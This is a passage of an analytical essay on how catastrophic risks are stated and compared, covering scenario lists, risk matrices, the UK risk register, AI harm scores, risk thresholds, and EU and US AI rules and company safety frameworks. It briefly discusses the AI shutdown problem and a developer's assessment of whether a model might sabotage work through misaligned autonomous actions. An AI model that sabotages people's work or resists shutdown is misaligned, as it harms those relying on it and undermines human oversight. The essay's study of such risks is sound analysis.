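Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that designers of safe AI systems need to relax both axioms, completeness and continuity. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't rank the answers but has to pick one may choose differently the next time, so a system trained on her choices will wrongly model her as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore allow answers to be incomparable. They give up continuity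 to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful system that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes that instruction. Their solution gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the system's other tasks. This is attractive when there is no doubt about which instruction the system has received. If there is doubt, the system might give up any amount of useful work to reduce its chance of disobeying by one in a trillion.

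### Comparing catastrophic risks

An analyst may leave some catastrophic risks unranked, but her agency should then compare each new proposal with both its current policy and the options it has already rejected. Otherwise two teams could each approve a change that is reasonable on its own and together raise the chance of one catastrophe from 1% to 7.4%. If the agency can't rank either of two measures against doing nothing and can afford only one, choosing one at random may still be better than doing nothing.

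Hare's puzzle affects how analysts should present their results. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. Plan 1 leads to X in the first and Y in the second, while plan 2 leads to a slightly milder Y in the first and a slightly milder X in the second. A table of scenarios would not show plan 2 doing better in either one, but a table of total chances would show that it is better overall. Because the case for M is stronger, the choice should rest on the totals. Doody's result also gives a reason to distrust a claim that a plan "does better in five scenarios out of six", because a change in the type of harm may hide a large loss in the sixth.

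Someone who gives priority to preventing extinction can put a number on that priority. If she would let ten million people die to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, she treats extinction as at least as bad as 10¹³ deaths, more than a thousand times the present population. Others can then dispute that figure. If she says that no number of deaths would be as bad as extinction, her ranking of policies depends entirely on which has the lower chance of extinction. When she can't tell from the evidence which one does, she can't rank them, even if one would certainly save a hundred million more lives.

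## Keeping harms separate: scenario lists, risk matrices and limits

An analyst who can't say how many deaths are as bad as the loss of self-government can still report the probability of each harm separately. Some safety engineers prefer to report risks this way even when every harm is a death, because they think a single number leaves out too much.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability p and its damage x:

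R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They find it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and prefer probability *and* consequence. Multiplying can make a likely minor accident and an unlikely major one count as the same risk, though they consider the two "clearly not the same thing at all".

An engineer can turn the list into a curve by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. For each amount of damage, the curve gives the chance of at least that much. When damage is measured in deaths, the curve is called a frequency–fatality curve. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made such curves famous by comparing nuclear accidents with air crashes, dam failures and other disasters.

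Suppose a crash on a road kills ten people once every ten years on average, and a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that would kill 10,000 people. Each causes one expected death a year, but their curves are very different.

| Deaths in a single event | Yearly frequency, road | Yearly frequency, dam |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| At least 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| At least 11 | 0 | 0.0001 |
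| At least 10,000 | 0 | 0.0001 |

If F(n) is the yearly frequency of events that kill at least n people, then

expected deaths a year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

This is ten terms of 0.1 for the road and 10,000 terms of 0.0001 for the dam, and both add up to 1. The expected loss is the area under the curve, which is the same for the road's tall, narrow curve and the dam's low, wide one. Over fifty years, the road is more than 99% likely to have at least one fatal crash, while the dam has about a 0.5% chance of failing. A local government that knows only the expected loss can't tell whether it needs more ambulances or an evacuation plan.

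If one option's curve is below another's at every number of deaths, anyone who wants fewer deaths should prefer it, without having to decide whether fifty deaths are exactly fifty times as bad as one. When the curves cross, as they do here, choosing between the options requires some such judgement. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a utility function could reduce each curve to a number, but they think this loses a great deal of information. They would rather show people both curves and ask whether the safer design is worth its extra cost.

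Like Keynes's direct judgement of the whole situation, this allows two officials to reach opposite verdicts. But the curves at least let them see where they disagree, for example about how much worse it is to lose a whole town at once.

### Several kinds of damage

Kaplan and Garrick also allow damage to have several parts, such as deaths and lost property. The curve then becomes a surface, which gives the probability that deaths exceed one level and property losses exceed another. They illustrate this with a table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel 1,000 miles. The table keeps the number of people exposed separate from the radiation dose each receives, so neither has to be converted into the other.

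A surface also shows whether harms occur together, which separate curves do not. Suppose two policies each leave a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths and a 1% chance that a country loses self-government. Both harms would result from the same war under the first policy, but from unrelated causes under the second. The policies have identical curves for each harm, but the chance of at least one harm is 1% under the first and almost 2% under the second. Someone who thinks a country can recover from either harm but not from both might still prefer the second policy.

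RAND, a US research organisation, developed a method of this kind for the Department of Homeland Security and published it as *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018). RAND describes each threat by six categories of consequence: economic damage, deaths and injuries, environmental damage, disruption of infrastructure, wellbeing, and essential functions of the state. Its analysts consider some of these harder to value than others, which is a good reason not to add them up too early.

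### Scenarios nobody has thought of

A list of scenarios is useful only if it includes the ones that matter. In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. Garrick later wrote that he considered incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

This evidence is much stronger against frequent accidents than against rare ones. Suppose reactors of one type have run for a combined 1,000 years without an accident that was missing from the list. If such accidents happened once every 100 years of operation on average, the chance of this record would be about 1 in 22,000. If they happened once every 100,000 years, it would be 99%. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about the rarest accidents, which may also be the worst. It also provides no evidence about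 how much damage an unimagined accident would do, which someone must still decide.

Kaplan and Garrick deal with thin evidence by drawing a family of curves instead of one. An analyst might be 50% confident that accidents killing at least 100 people happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and 90% confident that they happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Each statement belongs to a different curve, and the gap between the curves shows how uncertain she is. Keynes wanted to distinguish a well-evidenced probability from a poorly evidenced one, and this method does so without combining probability and strength of evidence in a formula. Kaplan and Garrick also claim that two rational people with the same evidence must draw the same curves, which is less convincing because people can reasonably start from different prior probabilities when there is little evidence.

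Their definition is still in use. Paté-Cornell (2025) cites it in describing risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes.

### What a risk matrix hides

Few organisations publish families of curves. Many instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, and place each risk in a cell. The cells usually range from green for low priority to red for high priority. Whoever colours the matrix has to decide which combinations of likelihood and impact are equally serious, so the matrix does not keep the two fully separate.

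A single cell can also contain very different risks. A cell for likelihoods of 1% to 10% and impacts of 100 to 10,000 deaths includes both a 1% chance of 100 deaths (one expected death) and a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths (1,000 expected deaths). The matrix gives both risks the same rating, although the second has a thousand times the expected loss.

A risk in a lower cell can even have a greater expected loss than one in a higher cell. A 0.9% chance of 9,000 deaths amounts to 81 expected deaths but falls in the lower cell, which covers likelihoods of 0.1% to 1%. A 2% chance of 200 deaths stays in the higher cell, although it amounts to only four expected deaths.

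In a 2008 mathematical analysis of these problems, the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can also give a higher rating to a smaller risk than to a larger one. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through his proofs, describes this as very counter-intuitive and therefore sets out the argument in detail.

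Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice if more likely harms tend to be less severe. Suppose likelihood p and severity x both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both are below 0.5, and "medium" if just one is above. Suppose also that p + x = 0.75 for every risk.

| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
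| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The expected loss is at least 0.125 for every "low" risk on this line and below 0.125 for every "medium" risk. An official who always deals with medium risks before low ones therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right.

Likelihood and severity often vary in opposite directions, because minor accidents are usually more common than disasters, but they rarely follow such an unfavorable line. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's claim on the risks of infection from blood transfusions, where the more common infections tended to be less severe. They confirmed the problem but found that its practical scope was limited in their data. They concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

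Cox judges a matrix by whether it ranks risks as expected loss would. This is a fair test if an organisation uses the matrix as a simple substitute for multiplying probability by harm. It is less relevant to someone who denies that deaths and self-government have a common unit, because she thinks there is no correct expected loss to compare the matrix with. But she then needs another reason for colouring the cells as they are, because whoever colours two cells with different harms red has decided that they deserve the same priority.

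### The UK's single score for seven kinds of impact

The British government assesses national emergencies in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which covers 95 risks and scenarios, from pandemics to a nuclear miscalculation abroad. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of events after excluding very unlikely ones. They then place this scenario on a matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of impact.

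In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government lists seven dimensions of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The single impact score is "driven by the most severe consequences" across them. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials scored each dimension from 0 to 5 and then combined the scores. Neither publication gives a formula.

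The formula can change which emergency ranks higher. In 2015, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used the mean of five scores. Suppose one emergency scores 5 for human welfare and 0 on the other six dimensions, while another scores 3 on all seven. Their means are about 0.7 and 3, so the second ranks higher, but the first ranks higher if each emergency is given its highest score. The newer wording suggests something closer to the highest score, which prevents low scores on other dimensions from masking a severe harm. However, an emergency with seven severe effects may then score no higher than an emergency with one.

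Each level of impact also implies an exchange rate between deaths and money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a "moderate" impact means up to 200 deaths or a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. In *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, ITPro reported that an earlier edition had associated "catastrophic" risks with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds. If the levels have stayed the same, 200 deaths are equivalent to about £1 billion at the top of the moderate band, or £5 million a death. At the bottom of the catastrophic band, 1,000 deaths are equivalent to £10 billion, or £10 million a death. Probably nobody intended the implied price of a life to double between the two levels. It likely does so because the limits for cost increase faster than the limits for deaths.

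Multiplying likelihood by impact creates a further problem, because two risks can tie on one kind of harm but not on another. Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* points out that in the 2025 register, a failure of the national electricity grid scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, while a disaster in the overseas territories scored 3 and 5. The register doesn't publish the products of these scores, but readers can easily calculate that both are 15. Each level of likelihood is about five times the one below. If each level of impact also means five times as many deaths, the two risks have the same expected deaths. If each level means ten times the cost, the grid failure has about four times the expected cost.

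The columns are not quite comparable either. The government estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but the likelihood of deliberate attacks over two. A 5% chance is about 1% a year over five years and about 2.5% a year over two, so the annual likelihoods of two risks in the same column can differ by a factor of 2.5.

In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office also grouped some sensitive risks together and published the average of their scores. Because the scale is logarithmic, this understates the average harm. Suppose a group contains one emergency costing £500 million (level 3) and one costing £50 billion (level 5). Their average score is 4, the level for billions of pounds, but their average cost is more than £25 billion, which belongs in level 5.

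The rule for including a risk had a similar weakness. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) generally required evidence that a risk had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year, except for attacks by people with the intent and ability to carry them out. An accident with a 1 in 200,000 annual chance of killing everyone in the country would not meet that standard, although it amounts to roughly 350 expected deaths a year. An accident with a 1% annual chance of killing 200 people would meet it, although it amounts to only two expected deaths a year.

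In 2021, a House of Lords committee found the government's approach too centralised and opaque, and poor at dealing with extreme risks, emergencies that set off others, and anything more than two years away. The same year, the Cabinet Office asked engineers to examine its 2019 method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* recommended exploring a range of scenarios for each risk, studying how risks depend on each other, and being open about assumptions and uncertainty.

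These criticisms are mostly right, and the government has acted on some of them. It extended the period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, and the register now shows uncertainty and includes several versions of some emergencies. But the register still represents most risks with one worst case each, so readers see one point on the curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to publish. The government also assesses slow-moving problems separately, including climate change and the evolving effects of AI, so the matrix doesn't compare them with sudden emergencies.

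The 2026 edition adds a risk of interference with democracy. None of the seven dimensions covers self-government, so assessors presumably have to score that harm through its effects on security, public behaviour or the economy. They could describe it more accurately by publishing all seven scores and adding an eighth for self-government.

### Ranking AI harms by order alone

Some researchers try to avoid arbitrary severity numbers by using only the order of severities. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. The annotations record the kind of harm, such as physical or financial, and which of nine groups it affected.

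Vei and colleagues rank the groups by severity, from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9. For each kind of harm, they work out what share of its incidents affected each group. They plot these shares against the ranks and take the area under the curve as the score. With nine groups, a little algebra turns their formula into

score = (average rank − ½) ÷ 9

Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85, which means an average rank of about 8.2. Physical harms score 0.73, and financial and business harms score lowest, at 0.51.

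Vei and colleagues say that the score depends only on the order of the groups, not on the distances between them. Nobody has to supply distances, but averaging the ranks treats every step as equal. Suppose half the incidents of one kind of harm affect the lowest group and half affect the highest, while all incidents of another kind affect the sixth group. The average ranks are 5 and 6, so the second kind scores higher. Numbering the groups 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 keeps them in the same order, but the averages become 128.5 and 32, so the first kind scores higher. Ordinal severity levels have the same problem, but the formula makes it harder to notice here.

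Two kinds of harm can sometimes be compared using only the order of the ranks. One kind gets a higher average than the other under every numbering that respects the order if, for every rank, it has at least as large a share of its incidents at or above that rank, and for some rank it has a larger share. Readers can check this in *AI Harmonics* by looking at whether its curve ever crosses below the other's. Political and financial harms may well pass this test, since their curves are near opposite extremes. Many of the middle categories score between 0.67 and 0.73, and their order is much less certain.

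The score also depends on which groups of people are harmed rather than how badly, so a worker's death and a worker's lost wages count equally. Because it uses shares of incidents instead of totals, a category of harm with ten incidents can score the same as one with ten thousand. A category whose only incident was trivial but affected the general public would score 0.94, higher than any category in the study.

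Vei and colleagues tested their results by making small changes to the ranking of groups, swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and found that the order of the harms hardly changed. But when they calculated each score under the most and least favourable orderings, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. They call their own ordering illustrative, but it places vulnerable groups below the government, which many people would dispute. Moving vulnerable groups to the top would raise the score for physical harms, which affect them more than any other group in the data. The score can help show who suffers from each kind of harm, but a regulator shouldn't use it alone to decide which harms are most urgent.

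### A separate limit for each harm

A regulator can also keep harms apart by setting a maximum acceptable probability for each one. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals for people living near nuclear plants. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death from accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. These limits are about 1 in 2 million a year for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer. The first limit is four times as strict because cancer was already about four times as common a cause of death as accidents, so the regulator didn't have to decide that sudden death is four times as bad.

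Limits can also apply to a whole frequency–fatality curve. In the Netherlands, a guideline for hazardous factories allowed accidents killing at least ten people no more than once in 100,000 years, and accidents killing at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years. A tenfold increase in deaths therefore lowered the permitted frequency a hundredfold. A limit based on expected deaths would have lowered it only tenfold, so the guideline gave extra weight to large disasters.

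Regulators need to specify what each limit covers, because a limit for each reactor doesn't limit the total risk from all of them. American regulators also use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met that benchmark, the chance of such an accident somewhere would be about 4% each year.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed similar limits for advanced AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For instance, a limit might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. They think such limits are better founded than the more common practice of restricting systems with certain dangerous abilities. But because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, they recommend using the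 risk limits mainly to decide which abilities should trigger restrictions.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, consider a wider range of harms. Their eight categories include cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, discrimination, socioeconomic disruption, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They advise developers to compare a system's risks with what would happen without it, and to match levels of likelihood to levels of severity. They don't prescribe a probability for each outcome, and they say estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

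They therefore recommend a margin of safety. Suppose the limit for some catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and estimates of a system's risk range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. If the regulator requires even the highest estimate to be below the limit, the system fails, and its developer has a reason to find better evidence. This rule is sensible when the harm is irreversible, though it may block safe systems. How wide a margin to require is a value judgement, because it depends on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous system or to block a safe one.

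Kaplan and Garrick have a more basic objection to limits: no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and even a tiny risk is unacceptable if she could get the same benefits more safely. A risk above the limit may also be worth taking if every alternative is worse. Their argument shows that a regulator shouldn't approve a project just because it meets every limit, but it is compatible with using limits to rule out options before comparing the rest.

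### Whether limits conceal exchange rates

Economists often object that a regulator who sets a limit for each harm has chosen an exchange rate without admitting it. In the earlier example, the government couldn't rank option C (a 1% chance of harm X and a 0.5% chance of harm Y) against option D (0.5% and 1.2%). If it sets a limit of 1% for each harm, C passes and D fails. But anyone who puts k, the badness of Y relative to X, below 0.71 thinks D is better, so by setting the limits the government has chosen C over D even though it couldn't rank them before.

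It doesn't follow that the limits contain a hidden value of k. Consider two more options, which both fail.

| Option | Chance of X | Chance of Y | C has less expected harm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.01% | 1.01% | k is above 1.94 |
| F | 1.01% | 0.01% | k is below 0.02 |

No single exchange rate justifies choosing C over both E and F, so a government that treats its limits as absolute is not minimising expected harm at any fixed k. Either it is making a mistake or it has another reason for its limits.

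A regulator may have a good reason to set a separate limit for each harm. Many people think that everyone has a claim not to be exposed to more than a certain risk for other people's benefit, as D'Alembert thought about the citizens his imaginary country would sacrifice. A regulator might also want to compare a new risk with those people already face, as with the American nuclear goals, or want a rule that inspectors can check one harm at a time. None of these reasons requires judging how bad one harm is compared with another. They don't explain why a risk of 1.01% should be so much worse than one of 1%, but any rule with a cut-off has this defect, and a regulator can reduce it by examining cases close to the limit individually.

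The objection is much stronger when the regulator can't meet every limit. Suppose its only options are a 0.5% chance of X with a 3% chance of Y, or a 2% chance of X with a 0.5% chance of Y. Each breaks one of the 1% limits. A regulator that wants to minimise expected harm should choose the first only if k is below 0.6. The regulator can't choose between them using the limits alone, so it needs at least a rough exchange rate or some other basis.

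The objection also holds when the regulator sets its limits by comparing costs. Suppose it has £100 million, which could reduce the chance of X by 1 in 10,000 or the chance of Y by 1 in 100,000. If it sets a limit on Y that takes the whole £100 million to meet, and it considered nothing else, it has treated Y as at least ten times as bad as X and should state that judgment.

An outsider can look for such judgements by asking whether the regulator would relax a limit if meeting it became ten times as expensive. If it would relax the limits on both harms, it is weighing each against money. Suppose it would pay at most £10 million to reduce the chance of X by one in a million, and at most £50 million for the same reduction in the chance of Y. It then has an exchange rate of five X to one Y, even if it has never compared the two harms directly.

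## How estimates of AI risk now state probability and harm

Laws and company policies on advanced AI increasingly call for developers to assess how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. They seldom specify how to express either, so developers can usually choose between numbers and words.

### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues pointed out that this need not mean multiplying them. The definition appears in the European Commission's online text, *Article 3*, and is unchanged in the consolidated version of July 27, 2026, which Eduverse reproduces in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

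The Act also defines "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models. The definition covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but it doesn't rank these harms or give them a common unit. Similarly, a single death counts as a "serious incident" under the Act, and so does serious harm to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. This list gives no amounts, so we can't use it to work out how much of one harm is equivalent to another.

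Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter.

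The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the estimate in words, numbers or both, as "a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". The chapter gives three examples, which differ greatly in how much information they contain.

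| Example in the code | Are probability and severity separate? | Can a reader multiply them? |
|---|---|---|
| A score such as "moderate" or "critical" | No | No |
| A matrix cell such as "unlikely" and "high" | Yes | No |
| A matrix cell with a range of percentages and a range of euros | Yes | Roughly |

The code puts a multiplication sign between "unlikely" and "high", but these are words, not numbers. A developer who replaced the words with levels from 1 to 5 could change which of two risks looks worse by renumbering the levels.

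In the third format, a developer might report a 1–5% chance of €100 million to €1 billion of damage, which gives an expected damage of between €1 million and €50 million. This works for fraud or cyberattacks, but a developer who used it for fundamental rights would first have to put a price on them. The code doesn't require euros, though it suggests no other unit. None of the examples states a time period, so "1–5%" could mean the chance in a year or over a model's lifetime.

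Signatories also decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk, they normally define tiers based on what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, tests may miss some of what it can do, and people may get around its safeguards. Some researchers have proposed numerical limits, but the code sets no maximum probability for any harm.

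The hardest requirement for signatories is to judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. A developer who accepts ten independent risks of 1% each accepts almost a 10% chance of at least one harm. If the harms are of different kinds, the developer also needs a way to judge how bad they are together, and the code doesn't provide one.

Before releasing a model, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report containing their estimates and a detailed justification for the release. They must explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. With this information, a regulator can question a rating of "moderate" much more effectively than with the rating alone.

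The code's flexibility about formats is therefore easier to defend than it looks. If the code had required a percentage for every risk, developers would have invented many of them. The code also requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimation, so a one-word score may stop being adequate as methods improve. For now, one developer can answer with "moderate" and another with a probability distribution, and nobody can compare the two.

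### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Two American state laws do specify amounts of harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". California's definition, quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York adopted the same thresholds in State Senate bill S. 8828. California's governor approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed S. 8828 on March 27, 2026, and that enforcement begins on January 1, 2027.

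These laws use numbers for severity but only adjectives for probability. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", a phrase that one lawyer might apply to a chance of 1 in 100 and another to a chance of 1 in 10,000.

If we treat the two severity thresholds as equally bad, each person is worth

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = $20,000,000

Both states had earlier set the threshold at 100 people, which implies $10 million per person. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft of the Californian bill with that threshold, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the New York law as the governor first signed it. Halving the number of people without changing the dollar amount doubled the implied price per person, though probably no legislator had decided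 that people were worth twice as much. Judging by the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York wanted to bring its law closer to California's.

Some developers use similar thresholds in their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes xAI's threshold for misuse and the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework.

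| Law or policy | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
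| OpenAI | "Thousands" killed or gravely injured | "Hundreds of billions" of dollars | About $100 million |

The figure for OpenAI is based on an assumed 2,000 people and $200 billion. If "thousands" can mean 2,000 to 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" can mean $200 billion to $900 billion, the ratio could be anywhere from $22 million to $450 million per person.

The amounts per person are also hard to compare because they cover different harms. xAI's $10 million is for a death, and matches the value of a statistical life that American agencies use. The state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, but the US Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a death. On that scale, 50 serious injuries equal about five deaths, so the laws' threshold would imply about $200 million a death.

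### What an "or" threshold leaves undecided

A threshold of this kind gives at most one point at which two harms are equally bad. A full exchange rate would also apply to smaller and larger amounts, and to incidents that cause both kinds of harm. The table compares the laws' rule with one that counts each person as $20 million of harm, adds up all the harm, and uses a limit of $1 billion.

| Incident | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Total at $20 million a person |
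|---|---|---|
| 51 people seriously injured, no damage | Catastrophic | $1.02 billion |
| 40 people killed, $900 million of damage | Not catastrophic | $1.7 billion |
| 5,000 people killed, no damage | Catastrophic | $100 billion |
| No casualties, $2 billion of damage | Catastrophic | $2 billion |

Under the laws' rule, the second incident isn't catastrophic, although it is much worse than the first at any plausible rate. The rule also puts the last two in the same category without ranking them. It is enough to decide which risks a developer has to manage, but not which it should reduce first.

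Lawmakers may not have considered even SB 53's two thresholds, 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage, equally bad. They may have thought that the damage only just justified regulation and that the deaths were far more than enough to justify it. So the difference between SB 53's $20 million per death and OpenAI's $100 million doesn't show that OpenAI values people five times as highly as California does.

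The choice of which harms to count matters at least as much. The American laws count only casualties and property damage from a single incident. Ten separate incidents that each kill 40 people don't meet the threshold, although they kill 400 in total. The New York law also excludes falls in share value, so a $50 billion drop in a company's stock market value would not count as damage. An AI system that helped officials end free elections would not qualify unless people were hurt or property was lost. The European definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but gives no amount for any harm.

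### What developers say they will accept

We can't use a risk estimate to predict whether a developer will release a model without knowing how much risk the developer will accept. Stelling and colleagues looked for this information in the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

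One criterion was whether a company stated the maximum risk it would accept as severity multiplied by probability. No company did. Meta, OpenAI and Magic each scored 10%, the score for a minimal acknowledgement. Meta had written that it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI and Magic had given rough numbers for severe harm but had not said what probability of that harm they would accept.

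The companies did better at describing the outcomes they want to avoid. Meta scored 75% for this because it listed specific catastrophes in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% for its threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, although it set no such threshold for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. It also declined to set acceptance criteria for risks from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, because it considered its work on these risks exploratory.

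A company shouldn't necessarily aim for full marks on the criterion about multiplication. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to report both probability and consequence rather than multiply them, and a company could set a clear tolerance the same way by accepting, say, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models cause 1,000 deaths. Stelling and colleagues suggest measuring harm from cyberattacks in economic damage and harm from biological weapons in deaths, which avoids converting one into the other. The bigger problem is that none of the companies gave an acceptable probability, so nobody can check their decisions against a tolerance, whether it is stated as two numbers or as their product.

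Two other companies came closer to a method for rating risks. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of different harms from "low" to "very high". NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability. This product closely resembles the "risk priority number" of failure mode and effects analysis, and it has the same defect if NVIDIA's three factors are ratings.

Some frameworks contain precise numbers, but these describe what a model can do. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A tester could establish fairly objectively whether a model had reached this threshold. To estimate the risk, someone still has to judge how likely such a model is to cause a catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would be. Stelling and colleagues found that no company showed in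 advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to judge their safeguards relative to those of competitors. Anthropic argued in its policy that if another developer had already built a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Suppose competitors' models already create a 5% chance of some catastrophe, and one more model raises it to 5.1%. The company that built it can truthfully report adding 0.1 percentage points, because it counts only the increase over the risk its competitors have already created, but the public faces a risk of 5.1%.

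These scores describe only the companies' documents. A company may do more in private than it promises in public, or may break its promises. Scoring also requires judgement, and SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had helped to write one of the frameworks, that of the technology company G42. Some findings may also be out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026.

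### "Very low" and "low"

Developers also publish reports on particular models, and these often summarise a risk in one or two words. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September 2026.

In an earlier pilot report, published in October 2025, Anthropic examined whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophic outcomes". This partly separates severity from likelihood, because the outcome has to be catastrophic and "very low" seems to describe its likelihood. But the phrase doesn't distinguish a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people from one that kills everyone. A reader also can't tell how much each step in the chain of events reduces the risk. A model would have to act on its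 own initiative, its action would have to contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would have to happen.

"Low" is a higher rating than "very low", but we can't tell from the two words alone how much changed or why. The probability might have doubled or risen a hundredfold. It might also have stayed the same while the possible consequences got worse, or while Anthropic lost confidence in its evidence. Keynes would have treated that loss of confidence separately, because weaker evidence doesn't by itself make an event more probable.

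People also disagree about what such words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to this wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

"Low" is even harder to interpret when it describes a risk instead of a probability. A 1% chance of a short service failure is a low risk, but few people would say the same of a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who calls a risk low may already have accounted for its severity. A reader who takes "low" to mean a low probability and multiplies that probability by the severity would then count the severity twice.

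A developer might still have good reason to use words instead of numbers. If its estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, "low" is less misleading than "0.03%". A worse reason is that "low" is much harder to prove false than "less than 1 in 10,000". New York forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith, so a cautious lawyer may prefer the vaguer claim.

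### How surveys define the bad outcome

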